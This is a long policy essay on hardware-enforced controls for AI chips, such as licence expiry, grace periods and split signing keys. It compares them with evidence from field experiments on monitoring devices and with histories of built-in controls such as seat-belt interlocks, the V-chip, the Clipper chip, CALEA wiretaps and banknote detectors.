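A chip with an expired licence has to treat a smuggler and an honest operator with a broken connection alike, because it cannot detect the difference. Suppose a licence lasts *L* days and the chip keeps running for a grace period of *G* days after it expires. Once the issuer learns that a chip has gone astray and stops renewing its licence, the smuggler can use it for at most *L* + *G* more days. An honest site that renews at the last moment can survive an outage of *G* days. With a 30-day licence and 14 days' grace, the smuggler gets up to 44 days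 and the honest site can survive a 14-day outage. With a 7-day licence and one day's grace, the smuggler gets up to 8 days and the honest site can survive one day. Renewing early would help the honest site, but the choice of *L* and *G* still divides the risk between the government and lawful customers, even though it looks like a technical setting.

Small error rates also add up. If renewal wrongly fails for one chip in 10,000, and the failures are independent, a site with 10,000 chips has only a 37% chance of completing a round of renewals without a failure (0.9999^10,000). Operators already keep spares for broken chips, so isolated failures would be only a nuisance. A fault at the issuer would be far worse because it could stop every chip at once.

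Renewal requests reveal which chips are in use and roughly how much computing power each company has, which competitors and intelligence services would like to know. Intruders can also exploit a channel built for another purpose, a known problem with laws that require telephone networks to allow interception.

An operator can appeal against the refusal of a chip licence only if some person or body has the power to make the issuer grant one. Timing matters as much as who decides. An operator that disputes an ordinary licensing rule can sometimes keep working while a court considers the case, at the risk of a penalty. A licensed chip stops working when its licence and any grace period run out, even if the appeal is undecided. If an appeal takes six weeks and the grace period is two, the chips are idle for four weeks even if the operator wins. For 10,000 chips at an assumed rental price of $2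 an hour each, that would cost about $13 million.

### What the replies answer

Supporters of built-in mechanisms can fairly reply that institutions hide choices too. Auditors decide which sites look suspicious, and an agency can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Moses story is a good example. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes a passage of Caro's book saying that buses needed permits to enter the state parks and that Black groups found permits very hard to get. Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. If Caro is right, officials' decisions probably kept more people out than the bridges did and, unlike the bridges, left nothing a historian could measure.

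This is a strong answer to the claim that only machines have hidden politics, but it does not address immediacy or brittleness. A group refused a permit could complain, sue or turn up anyway, and a new commissioner could have changed the policy without replacing any equipment.

Another reply is that a published specification may be easier to inspect than an official's judgement. Anyone can read the expiry rule and test a chip against it repeatedly, but nobody can test an auditor on a thousand slightly different cases. With attestation, outsiders can also confirm that a chip is running the published firmware. These checks remove much of the opacity in a chip licence, provided the hardware matches its description. Publication helps much less with a refusal trained into a model, because people cannot read the rule from the weights. A specification also does not explain why the issuer refused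 to renew a particular licence, which is as discretionary a decision as any official's.

Engineers can also split a signing key among several parties. Suppose five organisations hold shares, any three can sign a licence, and each has an independent 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed. The chance that at least three fail, which would block the licence, is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single issuer with the same failure rate. Likewise, if each share has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has about a 0.1% chance of getting the three needed to forge licences.

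Requiring all five signatures would make forgery very difficult, but any one organisation could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and the chance of at least one failure would be about 23%. The calculations also assume that the organisations are independent, but if all five answer to the same government, one order could control them all.

Splitting the key answers the objection that one party has too much power, and partly addresses the worry about brittleness. It leaves open who chooses the five organisations, who sets the thresholds and who sees the data. It also does nothing about a flaw in the chip that lets owners skip the signature check.

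None of these replies removes the problem of stopping first and arguing afterwards, but an emergency override could. An operator would enter a code that kept its chips running for, say, 30 days, and would have to justify this to a tribunal later. In the six-week appeal, that would cut the idle time from four weeks to nothing, and the hospital could stay open over its weekend. However, a smuggler could use the same code to gain 30 days. The override would also turn a control that prevents a breach into one that records it, so somebody would have to read the records and punish misuse.

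## Experiments and natural experiments with monitoring devices

A device that only records breaches depends on somebody to read the records and act on them. Economists have tested how much this matters by giving a device to some schools, clinics or welfare offices and not to others. In most of their trials a lottery decided who got the device first, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Where a lottery wasn't possible, researchers used natural experiments, in which a change they didn't make, such as a new law, affects some people earlier or more strongly than others. None of these studies involved AI, but most tested a device that took over part of an overseer's work, much as a location check would take over part of an inspector's.

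### Cameras for teachers

Seva Mandir, a charity in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, India, ran about 150 village schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. In August 2003 the teachers were absent 44% of the time, even though Seva Mandir scolded the worst of them and threatened dismissal. It then gave cameras to the teachers of 57 schools, chosen by lottery, and left 56 others unchanged. In *Incentives Work* (2011), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan compared the two groups over 30 months.

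At the start and end of each school day, a pupil photographed the teacher with the class. The camera stamped the date and time on the picture, and heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons that set them. A day was valid if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

The charity changed the teachers' pay at the same time. Teachers without a camera got a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23. Teachers with one got 500 rupees plus 50 for every valid day beyond the tenth:

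pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, valid days − 10)

Twenty valid days therefore still earned 1,000 rupees, while a teacher with ten or fewer lost half the usual salary.

Absence averaged 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. These figures come from monthly unannounced visits by a separate team, so they don't depend on the photographs. After a year, pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools, a modest gain. About four years after the start, absence was 28% with cameras and 39% without, so the effect persisted at about half its original size.

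Seva Mandir had earlier tried a staffing reform, hiring a second teacher for each school, which reduced closures by 15 percentage points. The cameras did somewhat better without requiring a second salary. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate studies, but both studies involved the same charity and the same problem.

Few teachers cheated. The researchers had both a visit and camera data for 1,337 days, and the two agreed on 80% of them. In 7% of cases the photographs showed a valid day but the visitor found the school closed. In more than half of these, the teacher had left partway through the day and come back. In the other 13% the school was open but the day didn't count, often because the photographs were taken too close together. Teachers complained that they earned nothing for a day of four hours and 55 minutes, though a human supervisor might well have accepted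 it.

No school had a camera and a flat salary, so the trial could not directly separate the effect of the camera from that of the pay. Duflo and colleagues instead compared teachers' attendance at the end of one month and the start of the next. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st working day of a 26-day month could reach ten at most, and would earn 500 rupees whether or not she came in again, though the camera still recorded her attendance. Attendance among such teachers jumped when the new month began and their pay again depended on it, while teachers who were already earning the bonus showed no jump. If monitoring alone were enough, the new month should have made no difference to the first group.

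The researchers then modeled how a teacher decides each day whether to go to school, fitted the model to data from the camera schools, and calculated how many days teachers would work if the bonus were zero. One of their preferred versions predicted 12.9 days a month, exactly what the teachers without cameras worked (those with cameras worked about 17). On this evidence, daily monitoring without the bonus had no effect on attendance.

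The month-end jump is convincing evidence that the pay mattered. The evidence that monitoring alone did nothing is weaker. The researchers used the match with the comparison schools both to support that claim and to test the model, and the simplest version of the model had predicted only 1.3 days. The preferred versions also overestimated the effect of a later pay change, predicting between 17.8 and 20.2 days of work when the teachers worked 17.4. In any case, Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the trial, so teachers with a camera but no bonus would have faced little penalty for being absent.

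### Time clocks for nurses

Seva Mandir next tried a similar approach with government nurses in the same district, with a very different result, as Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo (2008) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*. In a survey in 2002 and 2003, the nurses' village health centres had been closed 56% of the time. The charity supplied time-stamping machines, each in a locked case with a password. Three times a day, the nurse had to stamp and sign a register on the wall of the centre.

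The first trial covered centres with a single nurse, where Seva Mandir monitored 33 nurses on Mondays and left 39 for comparison. The second covered centres that also had a second nurse on a yearly contract. There, it monitored 16 of these second nurses three days a week and left 12 for comparison. The charity passed its records to the health administration, which had announced penalties. A nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and could be suspended after a second such month.

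The clocks raised attendance at first. From May to October 2006, random visits on Mondays found 59% of the monitored single nurses at work, against 30% of the others. From November to the following June, both figures were 43%. The gap closed partly because attendance improved among the unmonitored nurses, and the early figure of 30% is based on few visits, because the researchers did not start checking the comparison centres until September. But attendance among the monitored nurses clearly fell, to about 25% by July 2007. The effect on the contract nurses lasted longer but also disappeared.

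The official records showed no rise in absence, but they showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly at a meeting or working in the villages, and more days with "machine problems". Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced it. The charity could do that only if it found her at the centre, so she had a good reason to stay away. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office.

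Seva Mandir could fix that loophole itself, but it had no power over the exemptions. Only the nurses' supervisors at larger health centres could confirm an exempt day, and they refused to share their lists with the researchers. Reported field work, which nobody could check, had risen, though the number of official meetings had not. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the administration had undermined its own scheme. The head of the district had wanted the penalties, and health officials could hardly object to a rule that asked nurses to turn up half the time. But the officials had to deal with the nurses' complaints, and granting exemptions was easier than cancelling the scheme.

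In terms of the four stages of spread, the clocks were adopted, installed and used throughout the period, but they were effective for only the first few months. Even while attendance was high, the nurses treated no more patients, perhaps because villagers had given up on the centres.

The two schemes used similar devices, so their results probably differed because of who handled the records. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, collected their photographs and paid them. The nurses worked for a government whose local officials controlled the exemptions and the pay. A location check on chips would also need exemptions, for chips in repair or at sites with poor connections, and whoever grants them could undermine the check without tampering with the chips.

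### Fingerprints and welfare payments

The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used fingerprints to identify recipients when paying them under two welfare programmes. The larger one guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays pensions to people who cannot work. In the work programme, the money used to pass through the same official who reported how much work people had done, so he could overstate the work and keep the extra wages. Under the new system, banks employed local people who checked each recipient's fingerprints against a smartcard and handed over the cash in the village.

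A lottery set the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the card system. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, measured its effect on leakage, the share of government spending that never reaches the recipients. After two years the cards handled only about half the payments in the subdistricts that went first, and the results count everyone there, with or without a card. Even so, households earned 24% more from the work programme while the state spent no more on it. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, in the work programme and by 2.8 points, or 47%, in the pension programme. Workers also received their wages about six to ten days sooner. The reduction in leakage from the work programme was worth $38.5 million a year, over nine times the system's cost.

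This reform changed both the device and the organisation, and Muralidharan and colleagues tried to separate their effects. Payments arrived faster for everybody in villages that had switched to the new system, including people who had no card yet, so the new organisation seems to be the reason. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint checks reduced fraud. But cards were not randomly assigned within villages, so these separate effects are less certain than the overall result.

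From 2016, the eastern state of Jharkhand put machines in the local ration shops where people collect subsidised food. The machines matched each customer's fingerprint with Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The same researchers ran a trial there across 132 blocks (subdistricts), and *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) compares it with the trial in Andhra Pradesh.

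The machines alone did not reduce leakage, which was about 20% with or without them. Customers made more wasted trips to the shop. Those who had not yet linked their Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. A dealer who was supposed to distribute 100 kilograms a month but recorded sales of only 70 would get 70 the next month. In the first month, the value of the grain the state sent out fell by 31%. Household surveys suggest that about 70% of this reduction was grain that would have leaked, and that the other 30% was food that legitimate recipients lost. The share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, estimate that 1.5 to 2 million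 people lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. The state temporarily withdrew the policy after complaints from dealers and recipients.

### Why similar technology gave different results

Part of the explanation is that the two programmes suffered from different kinds of fraud. In Andhra Pradesh, officials claimed wages in the names of people who had not done the work. This became harder once the money went straight to a person with the right fingerprint. In Jharkhand, a dealer could take a genuine customer's fingerprint and still hand over too little grain, because the fingerprint confirmed who the customer was but not how much they received. By Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes, the device itself provided much more of the solution in Andhra Pradesh than in Jharkhand.

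Muralidharan and colleagues give more weight to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh kept spending constant, so recipients gained whatever officials could no longer steal. Jharkhand wanted to save public money, and dealers who received less grain could pass some of the loss on to customers. Jharkhand also made things worse by holding dealers responsible for eight to ten months of officially unsold grain, much of which they had probably sold illegally or let spoil.

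The states also treated failed checks differently. Andhra Pradesh never made the cards compulsory, and it had generous procedures for paying people whose fingerprints did not match. Jharkhand made the check compulsory when about 23% of beneficiaries had not linked their Aadhaar numbers. Its main alternative was a code sent to a mobile phone, which was little use to people without a phone.

These explanations are plausible, but two trials in two states cannot show how much each one matters. The states also handed out different benefits, cash in one and grain in the other, and stealing cash is a different crime from giving short measures of grain.

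The speed of the two rollouts bears directly on whether built-in mechanisms spread readily. Jharkhand had machines in over 90% of its shops within six months, while Andhra Pradesh had converted only half its payments after two years. Jharkhand ranked 17th of 19 on one governance index and Andhra Pradesh ranked third, so installing the machines did not require especially good government. But the faster rollout had worse results, and Muralidharan and colleagues think its speed may have contributed to the harm.

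Neither state could have learned this from its own accounts. Spending in Andhra Pradesh did not change, which looked like failure, and spending in Jharkhand fell, which officials could present as pure savings. The researchers learned what had happened only by asking thousands of households what they had received.

India also offers a natural experiment in removing a control. The government introduced Aadhaar-linked payments for subsidised cooking gas in 89 districts, in six phases, then unexpectedly ended them. Prabhat Barnwal, whose work Muralidharan and colleagues review, found that households' recorded purchases fell by 11 to 14% under the new system and returned to their old level when it ended. Black-market fuel then became 13 to 19% cheaper, presumably because dealers could divert subsidised gas again. The control had therefore reduced fraud only while it was running. Barnwal had no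 survey of what households received, so some of the fall in purchases might have come from genuine customers.

### Pollution auditors and pollution monitors

The Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence on both an institutional reform and a monitoring device. Large industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation therefore risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

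In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the state regulator changed the arrangement for some of the plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund, and sending other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors still used ordinary instruments, but they reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution. This is good evidence that an institutional reform can work without a new device, although the plants were all in one state and the researchers helped run the scheme.

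Later, the government required 317 large coal-burning plants in the Gujarati city of Surat to install pollution monitors, according to Outlook Business' *Gujarat's Pollution Market Cuts Emissions by 30%*. The monitors continuously measured the particles leaving a plant's chimney, whereas an inspector could only take an occasional sample. A lottery then put half the plants into a market for pollution permits and kept the rest under the existing rules.

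A plant in the market needs enough permits to cover the emissions its monitor records, and it can buy or sell permits. Suppose two plants each emit ten tonnes and have permits for eight. If one can cut its emissions cheaply, it might reduce them to six tonnes and sell its two spare permits to the other. Total emissions fall from 20 tonnes to 16, and the plant with the lower costs does all the cutting. Without reliable measurements for each plant, neither the regulator nor the buyers could know how many permits a plant needed.

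Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* that plants in a pollution market emitted 20 to 30% less than plants outside it. They add in the published version that plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, compared with 66% compliance under the existing rules. The difference in emissions is the better measure, because the compliance figures slightly overstate the market's advantage. A dirty plant could comply by buying permits, an option it did not have under the older standard.

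Both groups had monitors, so the reduction measures the effect of adding the market. Measuring the effect of the monitors alone would have required a group of plants without them. But the 66% figure suggests that installing monitors while leaving the old rules in place was far from enough. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs.

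In China, a device alone had a large effect on reported pollution. Local governments used to collect the air-quality readings that their superiors judged them on, so they had a reason to report clean air. From about 2013 the central government automated the stations and received the readings directly. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 before-and-after comparisons around the dates when different cities' stations were automated. Reported PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

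The earlier figures must have been too low, since the air had not suddenly become a third dirtier. Some of the increase may have come from better instruments and some from an end to false reporting. People also searched online for masks and air filters more often after automation, presumably because they now knew they needed them. This is a benefit, even though automation itself did not reduce pollution.

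### Electronic logs in trucks

US law generally limits drivers of goods trucks to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made the records easy to falsify. Since December 2017 the federal government has required most long-distance drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The limits on hours stayed the same. Inspectors began full enforcement of the device requirement in April 2018.

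Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, treated the mandate as a natural experiment. Most large trucking companies already had such devices, so the new rule mainly affected small ones, and the large ones could serve as a comparison. The researchers looked at three outcomes:

- Violations of the limits on hours fell, especially among small companies.
- Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, rose among small companies.
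- Crashes did not fall.

The likely reason is that many truck drivers are paid by the mile. In a hypothetical case, a driver covers 632 miles in eleven and a half hours, at 55 miles an hour, but records only eleven hours. Under the new system, the driver could keep the same income by driving at about 57.5 miles an hour. The device measured time accurately, but time was a stand-in for tiredness, which was only one cause of crashes. Crashes are also rare, so a small benefit could have escaped notice.

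The mandate succeeded by the measure that the device recorded. An agency that looked only at violations of the hours limits would have reported that the roads were becoming safer.

### Who agreed to the device

Nearly all these studies start after somebody has agreed to install the device. Seva Mandir, the Indian states and the regulator in Gujarat were all willing partners, and a lottery or a legal mandate decided which places got it. The results therefore show fairly well what the devices did, but very little about how many other charities or governments would have refused them.

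Muralidharan and colleagues note that the United States took over 15 years to move all its Social Security payments to electronic transfers, and that the Philippines took five years to reach about 40% coverage in a cash-transfer programme. Converting half the payments in two years was quick by comparison. Weinberg's argument that devices need few decisions applies poorly to systems like these, because millions of people have to enrol one by one, but it applies better to chips, which need no such enrolment.

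Some organisations have also chosen to extend a device after seeing the results. Seva Mandir could not afford more cameras at first, so it kept them only in the schools that already had them, but by 2009 it had extended them to all its schools. *Reducing air pollution*, a podcast about the Surat trial, says that many plants outside the market asked to join it. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has started work on a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra on one for sulphur dioxide. The plants' requests to join don't necessarily show that they wanted monitors, because they already had them and the market gave them a cheaper way to comply.

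A successful device can also lose its political support. The leaders of Andhra Pradesh almost scrapped the smartcards because they heard mostly bad things about them. Muralidharan and colleagues explain that lower-level officials, who could no longer steal as easily, reported every malfunction and every inconvenienced pensioner. In Jharkhand, by contrast, activists complained that people were losing their food, and many officials dismissed them as ideological opponents of Aadhaar, although the complaints were largely right. Without independent surveys, leaders in both states could not tell whether complaints came from people the device had harmed or from people whose income it had threatened.

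### Device, institution or both

The table separates the effects of a device added to existing rules, an institutional change without a new device, and the two together. A dash means the study did not test that option.

| Setting | Device alone | Institutional change alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Rajasthan | Little or no effect, according to a model | – | Cameras and attendance pay: absence 21%, against 42% |
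| Nurses, Rajasthan | – | – | Clocks and penalties: 59% present on Mondays, against 30%; later 43% in both groups |
| Work programme, Andhra Pradesh | Fingerprints probably reduced leakage (not randomised) | New payment staff probably made payments faster (not randomised) | Leakage down 41% |
| Food rations, Jharkhand | No fall in leakage; some people lost benefits | – | Machines and smaller shipments: less leakage, but 30% of the savings came from legitimate recipients |
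| Plant audits, Gujarat | – | More truthful reports and less pollution | – |
| Plant emissions, Surat | 66% compliance with monitors under the old rules | – | Monitors and a permit market: emissions 20–30% lower than with monitors alone |
| Air-quality stations, China | Reported PM10 up 35% | – | – |
| Trucks, United States | Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving, no fall in crashes | – | – |

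Devices alone did best at correcting the quantity they measured, as with China's air readings and American drivers' hours. Effects on the underlying problem were larger and more common where wages, grain shipments or permits depended on the readings. The nurses' case shows that such financial incentives work only as long as the people who control them want them to.

Few of the studies tested institutional change alone, and only the Gujarat audits did so with a randomised trial. This may be partly because researchers tend to test institutional reforms that come with a device, since the device produces the data. None of the trials randomly assigned places to get either a device or an equivalent institutional rule, so they are much better evidence that devices and institutions work well together than that either is better than the other.

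These results may not carry over to AI chips, because the teachers, nurses and shopkeepers had little money and no technical help, while a company that wants forbidden chips may have plenty of both. A nurse who didn't want the clock to record her attendance had to break it, and Seva Mandir could see that it was broken. A chip smuggler would have good reason to pay engineers to make a diverted chip's replies look normal.

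## Case histories of rules built into cars, televisions, telephones and printers

Nearly all the experiments with monitoring devices began after someone had agreed to install one. The histories of older controls start earlier, with the proposal, and cover its formal adoption, installation, use and effect. Five of these controls had very different outcomes. Congress banned a device in cars just over a year after it became compulsory, most parents ignored one in their televisions, and almost nobody bought an encryption chip for telephones. Wiretapping functions in telephone networks and banknote detectors in copiers and image software spread very widely and are still in use.

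### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people who didn't buckle up, with air bags or with belts that closed by themselves. From January 1972, manufacturers had to fit either this automatic protection or a light and buzzer that came on when someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers could silence it by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

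Automatic protection then fell behind schedule, so NHTSA turned to an interlock as a stopgap. From August 1973, new cars would not start until the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts, or at least pulled them out. A single agency decision put the device into almost a whole model year of American cars.

The interlock increased belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found drivers wearing belts in 59% of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, and in 28% of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. This is strong evidence, because people who buy cars one model year apart are probably much alike. Belt use tended to be higher in newer cars, but one model year would hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points.

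Many owners then disconnected the interlock. NHTSA had some warning of this from the one trial it had funded beforehand. Drivers of rental cars wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with buzzers alone, and a third of them said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars. The interlock was also a nuisance when nobody was in danger, because drivers had to buckle up even to let the engine idle.

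Furious drivers wrote to Congress, which in 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or long buzzers. NHTSA instead required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. It tested the eight-second version on rental cars in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers buckled up with the reminder and 12.8% without it. Despite this result, the reminder was still compulsory thirty years later. By the late 1970s belt use was about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier, according to Automotive Fleet.

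Some opponents may have objected more to the design than to the principle. In a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 32% of participants favoured an ignition interlock, but about 80% would accept an interlock that locked the gearshift instead, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

### How belt laws overtook the device

State laws requiring people to wear seat belts were the institutional approach to the same problem. Congress set up an incentive programme for such laws in 1973, but no state passed one for the next ten years, according to the National Academies.

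In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ordered automatic protection in all new cars by model year 1990, but said the government might drop the requirement if belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The car industry, presumably hoping to escape the cost, set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby the states. By 1992 belt laws covered 93% of Americans. Much of the spread of these laws, an institutional rule, was therefore due to the threat of a built-in one. The states had missed Dole's 1989 deadline, so air bags came too. They reached every new car without provoking drivers as the interlock had, because an air bag requires nothing of the driver.

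By the early 2000s, 75% of Americans wore seat belts. The laws worked better where police enforced them. Belt use was 80% in states where officers could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in other states. Belt use averaged six percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totaled at least $30. The United States still lagged behind Canada, Australia and several northern European countries, where belt use was 90 to 95%, according to the National Academies.

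A belt law applies to every car on the day it takes effect, while the interlock reached only new ones. If new cars made up a tenth of those on the road, raising belt use in them from 28% to 59% would have raised the national rate by about three points in the first year. But if the interlock had stayed in new cars, most American cars would have had one by the mid-1980s, when most states still had no belt law. The law did better over twenty years largely because Congress had eliminated the interlock.

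### A television control that parents had to switch on

The V-chip lets parents block television programmes by their ratings. The broadcaster sends a rating code with each programme, the parent enters a password and chooses which ratings to block, and the television blocks programmes with those ratings. Using it is optional (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Congress required the chip in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and since January 2000 every new set of 13 inches or more sold in the United States has had to contain one.

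V-chips were installed smoothly, but few parents used them. By July 2001, 40% of parents had a television with a V-chip, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001*. Of those parents, 53% didn't know they had one, 30% knew and chose not to use it, and only 17% (7% of all parents) had used it to block anything.

The survey came only a year and a half after the requirement took full effect, so use was likely to grow somewhat as families replaced old sets. If every family had owned a V-chip and used it at the same rate, the share using it would have risen to 17%. Better publicity might also have helped. Among owners who knew about the chip, 36% had used it (17 out of 47). Publicity probably couldn't have raised use among all owners much above that rate, because the parents who already knew were likely to be more interested.

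The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) also found that more than half of all parents had consulted the ratings when deciding what their children could watch. Looking up a rating once is easier than programming a television, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from the labels, which people at the networks assign and parents can read without any chip.

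### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US officials feared it would soon stop police and intelligence agencies from listening to suspects. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls. Federal agencies would keep a copy of each device's key, which police could obtain with a court order. Officials called this key escrow.

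The government adopted the chip as policy, but no law required anyone to buy it, so the government tried to create a market. In 1993 it planned to buy 9,000 AT&T telephone encryption devices for about $1,000 each, according to a plan in the archive of the privacy group EPIC (1993). *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer for the Clipper version and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

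In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting out the government. The digital rights group EFF emphasizes this flaw and the massive public opposition, and considers the proposal dead by 1996. But the wider policy of key escrow outlived the chip, and the flaw can't be the whole reason it ended. In July 1996 the administration proposed letting private companies hold the keys. That October it offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to build products with recoverable keys. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on key recovery.

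Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute and concluded that the computer industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. Few foreign buyers would want a product whose keys the US government could obtain, and they had alternatives. A software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which ended any hope of a common system. William Reinsch, then in charge of export controls, recalled that everybody understood it "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

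The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the flaw, which came three years too early. But only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to an interview, and those who did had reputations to protect. One of them, Richard George of the National Security Agency (NSA), saw little influence from industry and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, said that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim about foreign sales. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the claim persuaded officials than that it was true.

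### Wiretaps built into the network

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept a target's calls. Congress authorised $500 million towards changing existing equipment. Because the law covered carriers nationwide, and a few large suppliers sold similar equipment in many countries, interception functions became a normal part of telephone networks in the United States and abroad.

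Police use these functions routinely. Telephone companies already helped with wiretaps before 1994, so it is hard to say how much the functions have added to crime-fighting, but the harm they have caused is easier to document.

Vodafone Greece had never bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps, but a routine equipment upgrade had installed the underlying functions. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used those functions to listen to about a hundred mobile phones in and around Athens, including the prime minister's. CALEA did not apply in Greece, so this was a failure of the kind of function CALEA requires, not of the law itself. The case also shows that a control can be installed where nobody has decided to adopt it.

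In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group may have spent months inside systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). Such systems can show a foreign intelligence service whom the US government is watching. US agencies later confirmed that intruders had copied information covered by court-ordered requests (The Record, *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*). By December, officials had counted at least eight affected companies.

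EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) says there is a widespread belief that CALEA's requirements made the attack possible. The agencies' statement supports the narrower claim that the intruders reached wiretap data. The intruders also stole customers' call records, which telephone companies would hold even without a wiretap law.

The government responded with an institutional rule to protect the built-in mechanism. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks, a decision that EPIC (2025) and other groups supported. The commission reversed the ruling that November.

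### Banknotes, copiers and Photoshop

In the early 1990s central banks feared that colour copiers would let anyone counterfeit banknotes. The copier makers, nearly all of them Japanese, feared that governments would respond by regulating their industry. According to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mainly on government documents, the makers' trade association proposed a compromise, a "voluntary arrangement" under which copiers and printers would mark every page with microscopic yellow dots that identified the machine. The scheme seems to have started in 1993. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving software to help read the dots, though no legislature had voted for the scheme and the public did not know about it.

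The dots help police trace a forged note after it is printed, but central banks also wanted to prevent the copying. In 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a detector that recognises a protected banknote and blocks copying or processing of the image. When they announced it in March 2004, several leading hardware and software companies had already adopted it voluntarily, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

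Customers had found out about the detector two months earlier, when one complained that Adobe's Photoshop was behaving oddly with a picture of a $20 bill. Adobe admitted that it had added the detector and kept quiet at the request of international bankers, according to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*. Connor (2004), an Adobe manager who had been expecting this, sent an email about the complaints headed "Cat's out of the bag..." to someone outside the company who had already given Adobe material for answering the press and customers. By May the detector was also in Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software, according to *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004). Even the programmers of these products did not know exactly how it recognised a note.

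Security experts disagreed about whether this mattered. Bruce Schneier called it a great system that stopped casual counterfeiters without affecting privacy. Gene Spafford thought Adobe should have told its customers, and wondered how closely the company had been able to inspect code it hadn't written.

Bradner (2004) noted in *Cisco next time?* that no law had required Adobe to do any of this. Business Recorder (2004) reported that summer that the European Central Bank (ECB) had asked for EU rules to make the detector compulsory, but the system spread by agreement in the meantime. The group of central banks and note printers behind it has grown from 27 members to 36, and its contract for the underlying technology runs to the end of 2029, according to Currency News. In a November 2025 legal opinion, the ECB (2025) described such systems as still in use.

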